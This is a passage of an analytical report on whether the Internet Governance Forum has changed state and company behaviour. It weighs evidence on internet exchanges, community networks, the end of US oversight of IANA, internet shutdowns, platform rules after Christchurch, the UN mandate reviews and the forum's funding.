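The IGF probably helped some engineers and regulators learn about exchanges and meet people who could advise them. Evidence that it changed a state's decision is thin. The programmes that supplied money, training and equipment explain more of the growth in exchanges than the IGF does.

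### Community networks

Community networks usually serve places where commercial operators see no profit. State policy matters to them because telecoms law is often written for commercial operators, so a village cooperative may be unable to afford the licence or get access to the radio spectrum it needs.

Community connectivity appeared on the IGF's agenda in 2008. Discussions at the 2015 meeting led to a dynamic coalition on the subject, which adopted a declaration with policy recommendations in 2016 and later published a practical manual. Canadian and Swedish development agencies gave early funding. Caeiro and colleagues found the subject in 118 sessions between 2016 and 2023.

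The clearest documentary trace of the IGF's influence on a state is from Brazil, where the regulator cited that manual when it recognised community networks in 2020. *Footprints* quotes the regulator's view that the manual set out a model Brazil could adopt and expand. The citation alone does not show that the manual changed the decision. Recognition was also a modest step compared with Kenya's commitment to support about 100 community networks from its universal service fund, which pays for connections in underserved areas.

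The evidence for other countries is mostly testimony. Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico have introduced operator licences for community networks, and Caeiro and colleagues present them as countries that brought feedback from IGF discussions into public policy. One interviewee from a Latin American civil society group said some of the IGF's recommendations in the region "actually became law", naming Mexico, Colombia and Argentina.

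Mexico is a doubtful example because its 2014 telecommunications law already provided for community and indigenous operators a year before the coalition formed. Local campaigners had been pressing for change, and Rhizomatica, one of the groups that led the work at the IGF, came from Mexico. The forum may have done more to spread Mexico's experience to other countries than to influence Mexico. Similarly, Argentina's regulator spoke at the 2018 IGF about its plans to assign spectrum for rural connections. Regulators elsewhere could learn from the talk, but it is not evidence that the IGF had changed policy in Argentina.

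The coalition's members also worked outside the IGF. APC promoted community networks directly to governments, and the Internet Society funded such networks. In 2022, governments at a development conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, adopted a resolution that referred to "complementary access networks", which include community networks. *Footprints* counts the resolution among the IGF's effects, but the same organisations could have sought it through the ITU without the IGF.

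The evidence that the IGF contributed is strongest for Brazil's decision. The forum plausibly contributed in the other countries too, since advocates used it to reach regulators and had a recommendation ready to give them.

### The end of US oversight

The US oversight role that caused the dispute in Tunis covered the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions: keeping the root zone file, distributing blocks of internet addresses to regional registries, and recording the numbers that technical protocols use. ICANN carried out these functions under a contract with the US government.

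On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department's NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. It said it would not accept a plan that put a government-led or intergovernmental body in its place. The US had therefore decided to leave, and had ruled out such replacements, before the IGF discussed the transition.

Groups within ICANN and the technical community drafted the plan. The organisations concerned with names, addresses and protocols each prepared a proposal, and a coordinating group combined the three. A separate ICANN group wrote new rules to make ICANN accountable without US supervision. ICANN submitted the package in March 2016, NTIA approved it in June, and the contract expired on 30 September.

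IGF participants discussed the plan while others were writing it. The African IGF held a session on it in July 2014, and the global meeting in Istanbul held a main session that September. Caeiro and colleagues argue that these discussions softened positions because nobody had to negotiate or speak for the record. A civil society interviewee told them that ICANN could not have engaged people on the wider politics of the transition without the IGF.

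The most useful testimony comes from a North American government official, who described listening to sessions, talking privately with other participants and drawing on both in policy recommendations. This is better evidence than general praise because the official was involved in preparing policy. But Caeiro and colleagues do not connect the conversations to any particular provision of the plan.

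Other factors help explain why the US acted in 2014. It had said in 1998 that it meant to hand the naming system to the private sector, although in 2005 it insisted on keeping its role. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance damaged trust in US stewardship of the internet, and that October the leaders of ICANN and other technical bodies called for a faster transition. Years of complaints at the IGF may have added to the pressure, but governments were making the same complaints before the forum existed.

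Caeiro and colleagues note that the subject later disappeared from the IGF's annual report and take this as a sign that everyone had accepted the outcome. However, a completed transfer would drop off the agenda even if some governments disliked the result. The IGF may well have made the plan easier to accept, but there is little evidence that it caused the US decision to leave or determined what replaced US oversight.

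### Who makes internet policy

Governments came no closer to agreeing on who should make internet policy. In December 2012 they met in Dubai under the ITU, where only governments vote, to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Some wanted the agreement to support a larger ITU role in internet policy, but others objected that this would extend intergovernmental control. 89 states signed, and about 55, including the US, did not.

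The IGF had by then met seven times, most recently a month earlier in Azerbaijan. Its past hosts were also divided. Brazil, Egypt and Azerbaijan signed, while Greece, India, Lithuania and Kenya did not. If regular discussion brought governments' positions together, these countries should have been among the first to agree.

Supporters of the IGF draw a different lesson. Caeiro and colleagues credit it with part of the difference between the breakdown in Dubai and the orderly transition that began in 2014. But in Dubai many governments had to accept the same text, while the transition needed one government to give up a power it already held, and no other state could veto that choice.

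The second test concerned "enhanced cooperation", a phrase vague enough to have made agreement possible in Tunis. A UN working group tried and failed to agree on recommendations for it in 2013 and 2014. A second group, with members from governments, business, civil society and the technical community, met from September 2016 to January 2018 under a Brazilian chair. Some governments wanted a new intergovernmental body for internet policy, while others thought existing arrangements were sufficient, and this group also ended without agreed recommendations.

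Neither group was part of the IGF, so we can't infer much from their failure about how well the IGF ran its meetings. But their failure counts against the idea that open discussion gradually resolves this kind of conflict. After more than a decade of annual IGF meetings, governments still disagreed about what the Tunis Agenda had asked them to do.

### Internet shutdowns and the IGF's hosts

Internet shutdowns are the clearest case of state conduct getting worse. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), by the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, lists 289 shutdowns in 2023, 304 in 2024 and 313 in 2025, when 52 countries were affected. The Wire (2026), reporting on the same data, says that 28 countries were affected in 2016 and that 75 shutdowns continued from 2025 into 2026. In January 2026, UN Geneva (2026) reported a warning from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency,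 that governments facing large demonstrations had already imposed new blanket shutdowns.

In Africa, where supporters see the IGF's greatest practical success, internet shutdowns rose from 21 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, affecting 15 countries each year. The 2024 count comes from the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns at Record High in Africa as Access 'Weaponised'*, and the 2025 count from Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026).

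Part of the long-term rise may come from better detection. Hundreds of organisations now report shutdowns, and the coalition revises its figures as it learns of more cases. Its first published total for 2024 was 296. The totals also include blocks on messaging and social media services, and one government can add dozens by issuing local orders. Even so, an increase from 28 countries to 52 is large, and nothing in the data suggests that governments are giving up the practice.

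Host governments make a useful test, because hosting brings officials into close contact with the forum and draws attention to their own conduct. Several hosts have restricted the internet shortly before, during or after their turn:

- Egypt hosted in 2009 and cut off almost the entire country in January 2011, during mass protests.
- Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube in March 2014, six months before the meeting in Istanbul.
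- Ethiopia hosted in 2022 while much of its Tigray region was still offline after two years of war.

India, which hosted the IGF in 2008, imposed 84 internet shutdowns in 2024, according to TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025). Only Myanmar, with 85, had more. The Wire lists Lithuania, which hosted the IGF in 2010, and the United States among the countries that appeared in the count for the first time in 2025.

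Hosts are not a random sample, and some governments may volunteer partly to improve their reputation. Other hosts, such as Norway and Switzerland, have no comparable record, but they probably did not need the IGF to persuade them. The forum may also have deterred some shutdowns, though such an effect would leave little evidence. Still, neither Caeiro and colleagues nor *Footprints* includes shutdowns among the case studies of the IGF's impact.

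Uganda shows how a government can use the forum and ignore the values behind it. One of Caeiro and colleagues' interviewees said that the communications ministry used the national IGF in 2009 and 2010 to present draft laws on computer crime and gather comments on them. If that account is right, the forum affected how Uganda made policy. In January 2021 the same government cut off the country's internet during a presidential election.

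### Which states moved, and how long it took

The three changes that supporters cite took years to follow the first discussions at the IGF.

| Change | First discussed at the IGF | Action | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth of African exchanges | By 2007 | 2011–2015 | 4 to 8 |
| Brazil's recognition of community networks | 2008 | 2020 | 12, or 5 from the coalition's start |
| End of US oversight | By 2007 | Announced in 2014, completed in 2016 | 7 to 9 |

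An evaluator who looked for results in 2010, at the end of the IGF's first five-year mandate, would have found none of the three changes. The intervals do not measure how long the IGF takes to work, however, because other causes contributed to every change.

The states that acted on internet exchanges and community networks were mostly in Africa and Latin America, where regulators had a practical problem and often lacked specialists. The IGF gave them access to people who had dealt with the same problem elsewhere. Their decisions generally allowed operators or communities to do something new, and the state lost little by agreeing. The end of US oversight fits this pattern less well, because a powerful government gave up a role. But it did so after that role had become a diplomatic burden, and on the condition that no other government would take its place.

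The IGF has almost no record of getting governments to accept a rival view of who makes policy or to stop cutting off their own citizens' internet access. Its influence has varied more by issue than by state, depending on what each government stands to lose. Brazil's regulator cited the coalition's manual eight years after Brazil signed the Dubai treaty. India, like the US, refused to sign the treaty, and has since become one of the world's most frequent users of internet shutdowns.

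## Did the IGF change what companies do?

There is less evidence that the IGF influenced companies than that it influenced states, even though companies should be easier for a discussion forum to influence. A platform can change its rules within days and without a vote in parliament, and an employee who hears a good idea at an IGF workshop may work closely with the people who write those rules. Caeiro and colleagues say the IGF helped shape how platforms responded to online harms, but they name no rule that a platform changed because of an IGF discussion.

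### Which companies attend, and whom they send

Business is well represented at the IGF, but its share of participants varies widely from year to year. It rose by 11 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, according to the IGF's 2023 statistics, then fell by almost half over the next two years. The table combines those figures with the IGF's 2024 and 2025 statistics.

| Meeting | Private sector | Governments | Civil society |
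|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 2023 | 37% | 16% | 24% |
| Riyadh, 2024 | 25% | 48% | 12% |
| Lillestrøm, 2025 | 19% | 27% | 32% |

The 2025 statistics also give a private-sector share of 14%, but only 19% fits the six-point fall they report from 2024.

The host country probably explains much of the variation. Japan sent the most people to Kyoto, and the government share tripled when Saudi Arabia hosted. In *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism*, Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses (2021) examined registration data over a longer period, from 2006 to 2020. They found that civil society was the largest group and that private-sector participation had grown somewhat since 2017. They called their findings provisional because the data had gaps and the IGF had not collected them consistently.

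None of these figures measures the presence of the large platforms. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses could not tell types of company apart, so an employee of a local internet provider counts the same as an executive from Google. In 2025 the private sector made up 10% of participants from developed countries, where most of the large platforms have their headquarters, and 23% of those from developing countries.

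Meta, OpenAI and TikTok took part in the IGF in 2025 (Samaa TV, 2025), and the IGF lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the donors to its trust fund. The people who speak for the platforms there tend to be senior specialists. At a 2019 session on terrorist content, the company speakers were Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, and Brian Fishman, Facebook's policy director for counterterrorism (Digital Watch, *Addressing terrorist and violent extremism content online*, 2019). Two months earlier, Facebook had sent its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, to a meeting of national leaders on the same subject. At a 2025 session on the IGF's future, the deputy head of a European telecoms association spoke for business (Digital Watch, *A unified call for a stronger digital future at IGF 2025*, 2025).

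These few examples suggest that companies do not treat the IGF as a place to make commitments. The IGF could still influence what they do, because a specialist who drafts content rules may learn more from a workshop than a chief executive would.

Some civil society groups think companies are losing interest. GISWatch's *Diminishing returns* (2024), an essay on technology companies in multistakeholder forums, says their presence at the IGF and in the WSIS process is declining. It argues that companies now deal directly with the states that license, regulate and increasingly buy from them, while the forums have too little influence on national decisions to be worth the effort. The essay gives no attendance figures, and the private-sector share of IGF participants had reached its highest level since at least 2016 a year earlier, in Kyoto. The two observations could both be right if many smaller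 firms came to Kyoto while the platforms sent fewer or less senior people.

### Gender-based violence and disinformation

Online gender-based violence includes threats, stalking and the sharing of intimate images without consent. An IGF best practice forum on gender worked on the subject, and participants debated it actively until 2021. Caeiro and colleagues say this debate "sparked action by the private sector". Their evidence comes from one interviewee from an African civil society group, who said the work had made platforms aware that they needed to be more concerned and had given campaigners a chance to engage with them.

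Companies can be aware of a problem without acting on it. The interviewee, as quoted, does not name a platform, a rule or a date, and platforms were hearing the same complaints from users, journalists and campaigners outside the IGF. The interviewee also thought the work had encouraged well-meant legislation that could cause problems in some countries. If so, the IGF may have affected companies through governments.

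The main example on disinformation also involves a government. Brazilian parliamentarians attended the 2019 meeting in Berlin, and a year later one of them wrote a bill to regulate disinformation. A civil society interviewee told Caeiro and colleagues that some of the Berlin debates had "translated into" the draft, and that the same parliamentarians invited experts they had spoken to in 2019 to the first drafting meetings. This account is more useful than most testimony because it identifies the people, the meeting and the document. But a bill does not bind platforms until it becomes law, so it is not evidence that companies changed what they did.

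The same interviewee recalled that the Brazilians had heard in Berlin about plans for what became the EU's Digital Services Act. The IGF may therefore have helped bring a European idea to Brazil. In 2022 and 2023, sessions on disinformation often discussed the European law and Britain's Online Safety Act, which suggests that legislators were by then setting the forum's agenda.

### The Christchurch Call

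On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Paul Ash, who coordinated the New Zealand government's response, told an IGF session in 2021 that Facebook took down 1.5 million copies of the video over the following weekend. Sympathisers had helped it spread by editing it to get past the platforms' filters.

One interviewee from a North American company told Caeiro and colleagues that the IGF's "most tangible impact" was to shape what followed, especially through conversations in Berlin. The interviewee named two results: the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body founded by four technology companies. But the IGF met in Berlin in November 2019, after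 the Call was launched in May 2019 and GIFCT was founded in 2017, so the conversations there are unlikely to have had a large effect on either.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March | The attack |
| 14 May | Facebook announces stricter rules for livestreaming |
| 15 May | Governments and companies launch the Call in Paris, and GIFCT's founders issue a nine-point plan |
| 23 September | Sandberg presents a plan to make GIFCT independent, and Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern unveils a crisis response plan |
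| 27 November | The IGF discusses terrorist content in Berlin |

The companies had made their main commitments six months before the Berlin session. The nine-point plan in GIFCT's *G7 Government and Tech Industry Leaders Meet in Paris* (2019) committed them to prohibit terrorist content in their terms of use, give users a way to report it, find suitable checks on livestreaming and publish regular figures on removals. The September announcements came at a leaders' event beside the UN General Assembly, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders’ Week*. GIFCT already planned to have an independent executive director and an advisory committee, The Free Press Journal reported. The next day, companies, governments and civil society groups discussed GIFCT's future at a side event that the UN's counter-terrorism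 directorate helped organise, according to UN CTED (2019).

Earlier IGF meetings may have contributed to the Christchurch Call, but its text credits previous work by the EU, the G7, the G20, GIFCT and three other initiatives without mentioning the IGF. The organisers also worked less openly than the IGF does. Access Now complained that they had written the text behind closed doors and convened civil society groups only a day before its release, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now highlights positive elements & shortcomings of Christchurch call* (2019).

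The IGF may still have influenced how the two initiatives developed. The interviewee spoke of their "evolution" and of understanding the roles that different groups should play. The Berlin session did cover these roles, and Gregoire, who spoke there, could have taken ideas from it into GIFCT. EuroDIG's *Tackling terrorist and violent extremist content* (2020) shows that she chaired GIFCT's board by June 2020. But the session seems to have left little impression on some of the people involved. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who belonged to the Call's advisory network and to several GIFCT working groups, was the moderator when the two initiatives returned to the IGF in 2021. He believed that neither had appeared there before.

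Civil society groups could influence the Call through that network. APC did not endorse all of the Call's text, but it joined the network to press governments and companies to respect human rights when carrying it out. Companies have continued to cooperate, mainly within GIFCT. A record seven platforms joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic, according to its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

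Like the IGF, the Call was not legally binding. Speakers at the 2021 session acknowledged that nobody had settled what should happen to a company that kept breaking its commitments. Unlike the IGF, the Call had a specific list of promises and the personal involvement of heads of government, and it came soon after an atrocity for which the public blamed the platforms.

### One change in platform rules

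Facebook's livestreaming rule is a good case to trace because its date and content are clear. Before May 2019, Facebook removed posts that broke its rules and blocked people who kept offending, though it occasionally banned someone for a single extreme violation. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, announced a "one strike" policy in *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* (2019). Anyone who broke the most serious rules even once, anywhere on Facebook, would lose access to livestreaming for a set period, such as 30 days. Sharing a terrorist group's statement without context would count as such a violation.

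Rosen called the change a "direct result" of the company's review after the attack. The timing suggests political pressure as well. Reuters' *Facebook restricts Live feature* (2019) noted that the announcement came just before the leaders' meeting in Paris, where the companies were about to promise action on livestreaming. Fortune (2019) reported wide criticism of Facebook and YouTube for failing to remove the video quickly. The meeting may have influenced when Facebook acted more than whether it did, since the company had strong reasons to act anyway.

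Law is a less direct explanation, but it probably contributed. In April 2019 Australia made it a crime for online services to fail to remove such videos quickly, though the law did not require Facebook to restrict who could broadcast. The announcement mentions no law, lawsuit or advertiser. This is weak evidence that they played no part, since a company has good reason to present a change as its own decision.

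The IGF is the least likely source of the change. It did not meet between the attack and the announcement, and Rosen does not mention it. The attack and the Paris meeting are enough to explain the change, though staff might have remembered an argument from an earlier IGF session.

The lack of a documented case elsewhere is harder to interpret because companies usually write content rules in private and don't have to explain them, whereas regulators often publish drafts and cite their sources. An employee could return from an IGF meeting and change a policy without leaving a public trace. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't rule out small or gradual effects, such as a better understanding of how a rule works in a country where the company has no office. One interviewee from a small European company valued the IGF for contact that provides this kind of understanding.

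A large effect would be easier to detect. If IGF discussions had regularly changed platform rules, the Google and Microsoft staff whom Caeiro and colleagues interviewed should have been able to name an example.

### The Digital Services Act as a comparison

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create and to submit to independent audits. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Unlike the IGF, the law gives researchers a starting date, a list of duties and published reports, so they can compare a platform's conduct before and after the law took effect, or inside and outside the EU.

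Meta, a possible test case, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It has continued to report on how it handles disinformation in Europe, with a report covering Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp for the second half of 2025 (Meta, 2026). The difference between the two regions is consistent with European rules having some effect. But Meta may have chosen to start in the United States for other reasons, and it says that it is still evaluating whether its European practices should continue. The reports also follow a code that began as a voluntary commitment in 2018 and became part of the Act's framework only in July 2025.

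Publishing a report is also an output, and it does not show that people in Europe see less disinformation. The Act's effect on conduct therefore needs the same kind of proof as the IGF's. The Act's advantage is that platforms risk a fine if they ignore it, whereas Meta faced no consequence from the IGF when it dropped fact-checking in the United States after eight years of IGF sessions on disinformation.

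### The "containment box"

An interviewee from a Latin American company told Caeiro and colleagues that business values the IGF as a good "containment box", where companies can openly discuss content moderation, data flows and algorithmic transparency "before they get picked up by regulators".

On a favourable reading, the IGF lets companies hear about problems while they can still fix them cheaply, and helps officials learn enough to write better rules later. If so, some companies should have changed their practices after an IGF discussion and before a law required it.

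"Containment" could also mean keeping an issue away from regulators, which would support the wider charge that companies capture such forums. Business groups do use the IGF to lobby. ICC Belgium's *How business shaped the Internet Governance Forum 2024* describes a delegation that met governments in Riyadh and called for "avoiding policies that restrict innovation and data flows". If companies used the forum to delay regulation, there should be officials who put off regulating because discussions were under way, or who accepted a company's promise instead of a rule.

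Neither kind of evidence has surfaced, and the remark comes from one anonymous interviewee who may have meant only a safe place to talk. Open lobbying does not prove delay either, especially since companies can reach ministries without the IGF. Any delay in Europe must have been limited. Germany already required platforms to delete flagged hate crimes within 24 hours by the time of the Berlin meeting, and the EU adopted the Digital Services Act five years after disinformation became a major IGF topic. For Latin America, the interviewee's own region, the most specific example is evidence against containment, since the Brazilian parliamentarian who joined the debates in Berlin went home and drafted a bill to regulate the platforms.

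## The mandate reviews of 2010, 2015 and 2025

The UN General Assembly has renewed the IGF's mandate at every review, for five years in 2010, for ten in 2015 and permanently in 2025. In a 2026 statement the Internet Society called the 2025 decision "a recognition of the Forum's value". But governments may keep a forum because they think it influences decisions, or just because it suits enough of them and the rest don't mind it enough to oppose it.

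The outcome of a review looks the same whether governments care about the forum's results or only its convenience, but the way they reach it should differ. Governments that cared about results would ask for evidence and give a weak forum a shorter term or stricter conditions. If convenience were enough, governments with opposite aims could all support the forum, and its term could grow while the complaints about it stayed the same.

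### 2010: five more years

Under the Tunis Agenda, the Secretary-General had to consult participants within five years on whether the IGF should continue. China opposed its continuation most openly. In May 2009 its representative opposed an extension and called for talks between governments instead, according to the Internet Governance Project's *China ready to pull the plug on IGF* (2009). That November, AFP's *China says scrap UN Internet governance forum* (2009) reported that China had called for the forum's abolition, while the US, Japan and the EU backed an extension. However, in the full statement, reprinted in CircleID's *China Isn't Happy With the IGF* (2009), Chen Yin, who led the Chinese delegation, said that a five-year extension was unnecessary without reform.

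Chen's first complaint was that the IGF could not end "unilateral control" of critical internet resources, meaning the US role in the naming system. Chen also said that developing countries lacked the money to take part and that the forum duplicated work elsewhere in the UN. China wanted the UN to fund the IGF from its regular budget and to write rules of procedure for a new bureau that would run the forum. It also wanted governments to review the forum every two or three years. These demands would have given governments more control, but they would also have had the forum reviewed more often than almost anyone else wanted.

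The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which oversees the IGF's secretariat, produced the Secretary-General's report on the consultation, *Continuation of the Internet Governance Forum* (2010). Of 87 contributors, 24 favoured an extension without changes, 59 favoured an extension with improvements, and three opposed an extension without major reform. Only 26 contributors were governments. About 110 UN member states, most of them developing countries, had sent nobody to the 2009 meeting. Like the surveys from the same period, the consultation mostly recorded the views of people who already attended.

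The report offers little evidence of results. Its best example is that ministerial declarations at the Council of Europe and the OECD reflected the IGF's work. It also records that many participants found the forum's contribution to policymaking hard to assess, and that it "appears to be weak". The Secretary-General still recommended extending the forum's mandate for another five years, citing participants' strong support for an open discussion forum.

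The negotiations in New York better explain the outcome. Ermert (2010) reported in *Controversy Over New IGF Mandate, UN Role In Internet Governance* that the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of developing countries, and China submitted a draft that itself proposed five more years for the IGF. An earlier version had apparently included a Chinese proposal for an "authoritative and equitable international body" to govern the internet within the UN. Brazil had always wanted the IGF to make bolder recommendations. The International Chamber of Commerce opposed funding the IGF from the UN budget, arguing that a multistakeholder forum needed funding from multiple stakeholders.

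In December 2010 the General Assembly extended the forum's mandate by five years, called for improvements and asked for more sources of voluntary funding. China got a discussion of reform, but not regular UN funding, more frequent reviews or a new governing body.

### The working group on improvements

That discussion took place in a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which follows up on WSIS decisions. About 20 governments were members, and 20 people from business, civil society, the technical community and international organisations took part by invitation. The group could adopt a report only by consensus, and after two meetings in early 2011 it had no recommendations. In the United Nations' *Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2011), the chair blamed the short timetable, the political sensitivity of the subject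 and "a significant divergence of views among member States".

Three more meetings under a new chair led to the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2012). Its first recommendation was to "develop more tangible outputs", meaning that organisers would set policy questions before each meeting and afterwards publish messages showing where opinions converged and diverged. The group kept the forum non-binding and its funding voluntary. Its advice on outcomes included no procedure for adopting recommendations, though the Tunis Agenda allows the IGF to make them. Because governments disagreed about the forum's purpose, they could probably agree on little more than better reporting.

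Organisers have since followed much of the advice on procedure, but less of the advice meant to give the forum more influence. After an online discussion among IGF participants in April 2026, *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026) assessed the forum's condition. Esterhuysen took part in the working group in 2011. The table combines their account with the IGF Secretariat's report on 2025.

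| Recommendation in 2012 | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish messages on agreement and disagreement | Organisers publish messages, but compile them overnight from workshop organisers' submissions |
| Build meetings around set policy questions | Cassa and Esterhuysen still recommend it |
| Give the Multistakeholder Advisory Group clear terms of reference | Done |
| Improve remote participation | Done: the 2025 meeting was fully hybrid |
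| Publish annual accounts | Done |
| Secure stable and predictable voluntary funding | The General Assembly asked for a funding plan in 2025 |
| Strengthen the secretariat | The General Assembly asked for this again in 2025 |

The working group wasn't responsible for all of these changes. The pandemic, for example, probably did more to make meetings hybrid. Cassa and Esterhuysen think the messages work well for informing the general public about the discussions, but consider the overnight procedure inadequate for influencing international bodies.

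### 2015: ten more years

The IGF's survival was less controversial in 2015. Most countries supported renewal, according to Digital Watch (2021), and Mexico repeated an offer to host the next meeting. Brazil and Turkey, the two most recent hosts, asked for more tangible outcomes. Global Partners Digital (2015) had expected Brazil to support renewal while raising unresolved issues. *Users, Governments Give Views On Internet Governance Going Forward* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015) reported that a speaker describing an African regional consultation said the IGF had to be "not just a talking shop" to help countries with development.

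The Internet Society (2014) had argued almost the reverse, calling the IGF's model "uniquely successful" because participants did not negotiate decisions and could therefore exchange views freely. Brazil and the Internet Society both wanted the forum to continue but disagreed about what it should produce.

Negotiators argued over internet governance until the early morning. HuffPost's *Rough Consensus & Ambigious Compromise in Global Digital Politics* describes the result as an "ambiguous compromise" that reaffirmed core elements of the Tunis compromise. The General Assembly extended the IGF for ten years, twice the previous term. It also called for faster implementation of the working group's recommendations, which were more than three years old.

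Governments doubled the forum's term even though it had been slow to carry out agreed improvements. This suggests they were less concerned with its results than with avoiding another argument over who governs the internet.

### IGF Plus and the Leadership Panel

The most ambitious proposal for reform came in 2019, between the 2015 and 2025 reviews. The Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, suggested an "IGF Plus" as one of three possible models for global cooperation. It would have added to the existing forum a "policy incubator" to develop proposals for bodies with the power to adopt them, a "cooperation accelerator" to bring organisations together on particular issues, and an observatory and help desk to track problems and answer governments' requests for advice.

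The incubator was the most important addition because it would have given someone the job of turning discussions into a text and taking that text to a parliament, regulator or company for a decision.

The UN adopted only part of the design. In 2020 the Secretary-General backed the idea of a senior leadership body, and in 2022 he appointed the first Leadership Panel, which advises on strategy and promotes the forum. In 2025 the panel's chair was Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and its vice-chair was the journalist Maria Ressa.

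Participants were still proposing other parts of IGF Plus in 2026. Cassa and Esterhuysen recommended that the IGF move towards a policy incubator. Carol Roach, the outgoing chair of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, suggested that a help desk could support governments holding consultations on AI strategies. The Leadership Panel's future is uncertain, and Cassa and Esterhuysen write of its role "if it continues". They also note that neither the panel nor the advisory group is clearly responsible for ensuring that recommendations from evaluations and expert meetings are carried out.

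### 2025: a permanent forum

The 2025 decision was part of a 20-year review of WSIS, led by the UN ambassadors of Kenya and Albania. Negotiators had a first draft on 29 August. Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain, reports that governments objected to several dozen paragraphs of the third revision during a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a government objects before a deadline. Governments also rejected a compromise version a few days before the final deadline, and the President of the General Assembly had to intervene.

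Negotiators had little difficulty with making the forum permanent, but found it harder to settle what role governments should have in it. Some states, particularly in the G77 and China group, wanted a separate forum for governments only, according to the Internet Governance Project. They did not get one, and negotiators turned to a governmental track inside the IGF. *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, from the civil society project CADE, says that some governments saw the track as an answer to the old call for enhanced cooperation, while others feared it would weaken the forum's multistakeholder character.

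The final text calls on the IGF to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Like "enhanced cooperation" in 2005, the phrase allows different expectations. It could mean a meeting of governments where others may speak, or an open discussion that more governments attend.

The General Assembly adopted the outcome document on 17 December 2025 without a vote, but governments remained far apart. Ermert reported for heise online that the G77, the US, Argentina, Israel and others distanced themselves from parts of it. The US had asked for the most deletions and would have preferred the UN to stay out of digital policy altogether, while Russia wanted the UN and the ITU to have more authority. Yet the US and Russia both accepted a permanent IGF. Neither had much to fear from a forum that could not make decisions, and they are unlikely to have agreed that it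 worked.

The outcome document also contains little sign that governments examined the IGF's results. The Internet Governance Project points out that the document does not formally recognise the end of US oversight of the naming system, which is one of the changes supporters most often credit to the forum. A review of results would have had good reason to discuss it.

Still, the decision also reflected some support for the forum. Volunteers were running many of the national, regional and youth forums, presumably because they found the work worthwhile. The Assembly also asked for improvements, including more substantive outcomes, and called on other UN bodies to take those outcomes into account. This is good evidence that many people value the forum, but not that it changes policy.

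### Victory or absorption

The Internet Society called the decision a "significant victory". In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, Rosas (2025) argued that the IGF's community could now make long-term plans, including for its finances and programme. He also welcomed the Assembly's recognition of the national, regional and youth forums.

The Internet Governance Project thinks the UN has absorbed the IGF, and asks whether this will make the UN more open or internet governance more intergovernmental. In June 2025 the Project had proposed ending WSIS and making the IGF permanent outside the UN, alongside ICANN and other bodies that non-state actors created. It argued that engineers and companies were governing the internet before WSIS began, and that private investment has connected far more people than UN programmes have. It also argued that ending WSIS would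 force participants to say what value the process had added after 20 years of repetitive meetings.

The Secretary-General has convened the IGF from the start, and a UN department has long overseen its secretariat, so "absorption" overstates how much has changed. An independent IGF might struggle to attract governments that attend because the UN convenes it. But independence would have been a stronger test of how much participants value the IGF, because the forum could have survived only if participants paid for it and governments came without a UN invitation.

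Some of the forum's supporters also worry about absorption. Cassa and Esterhuysen, who support the IGF, warn that other UN bodies became more bureaucratic and less open as they grew more established. The new dialogue among governments will give an early indication of whether the IGF is going the same way. Even the Internet Governance Project thinks the dialogue could work if governments then discuss their positions with everyone else. If governments come to that discussion with their positions already settled, the Project's fears will look justified.

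### Who pays

The General Assembly made the IGF permanent without settling its budget. The forum relies on a UN trust fund for voluntary contributions, and host countries bear a substantial share of the cost of annual meetings. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) gives the trust fund's accounts for 2025:

| Item | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | 2.42 million |
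| Investment income | 0.10 million |
| Total spending | 1.90 million |
| Staff, included in spending | 1.17 million |
| Travel, included in spending | 0.38 million |
| Balance at the end of the year | 3.38 million |

The balance would cover about 21 months of spending at the 2025 rate. The accounts show no income from the regular UN budget. A fund this small depends heavily on a few donors. In December 2025 Germany announced a contribution of €1 million, equal to more than 40% of what the fund had received from all donors that year. The Internet Society's foundation divided more than $520,000 in 2025 among the fund, 37 national and regional forums and 25 schools of internet governance.

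In the outcome document, the General Assembly called for stable funding under UN budget procedures and asked the Secretary-General to submit a plan during its 80th session, which ended in September 2026. It did not specify how much of the funding would come from the regular budget.

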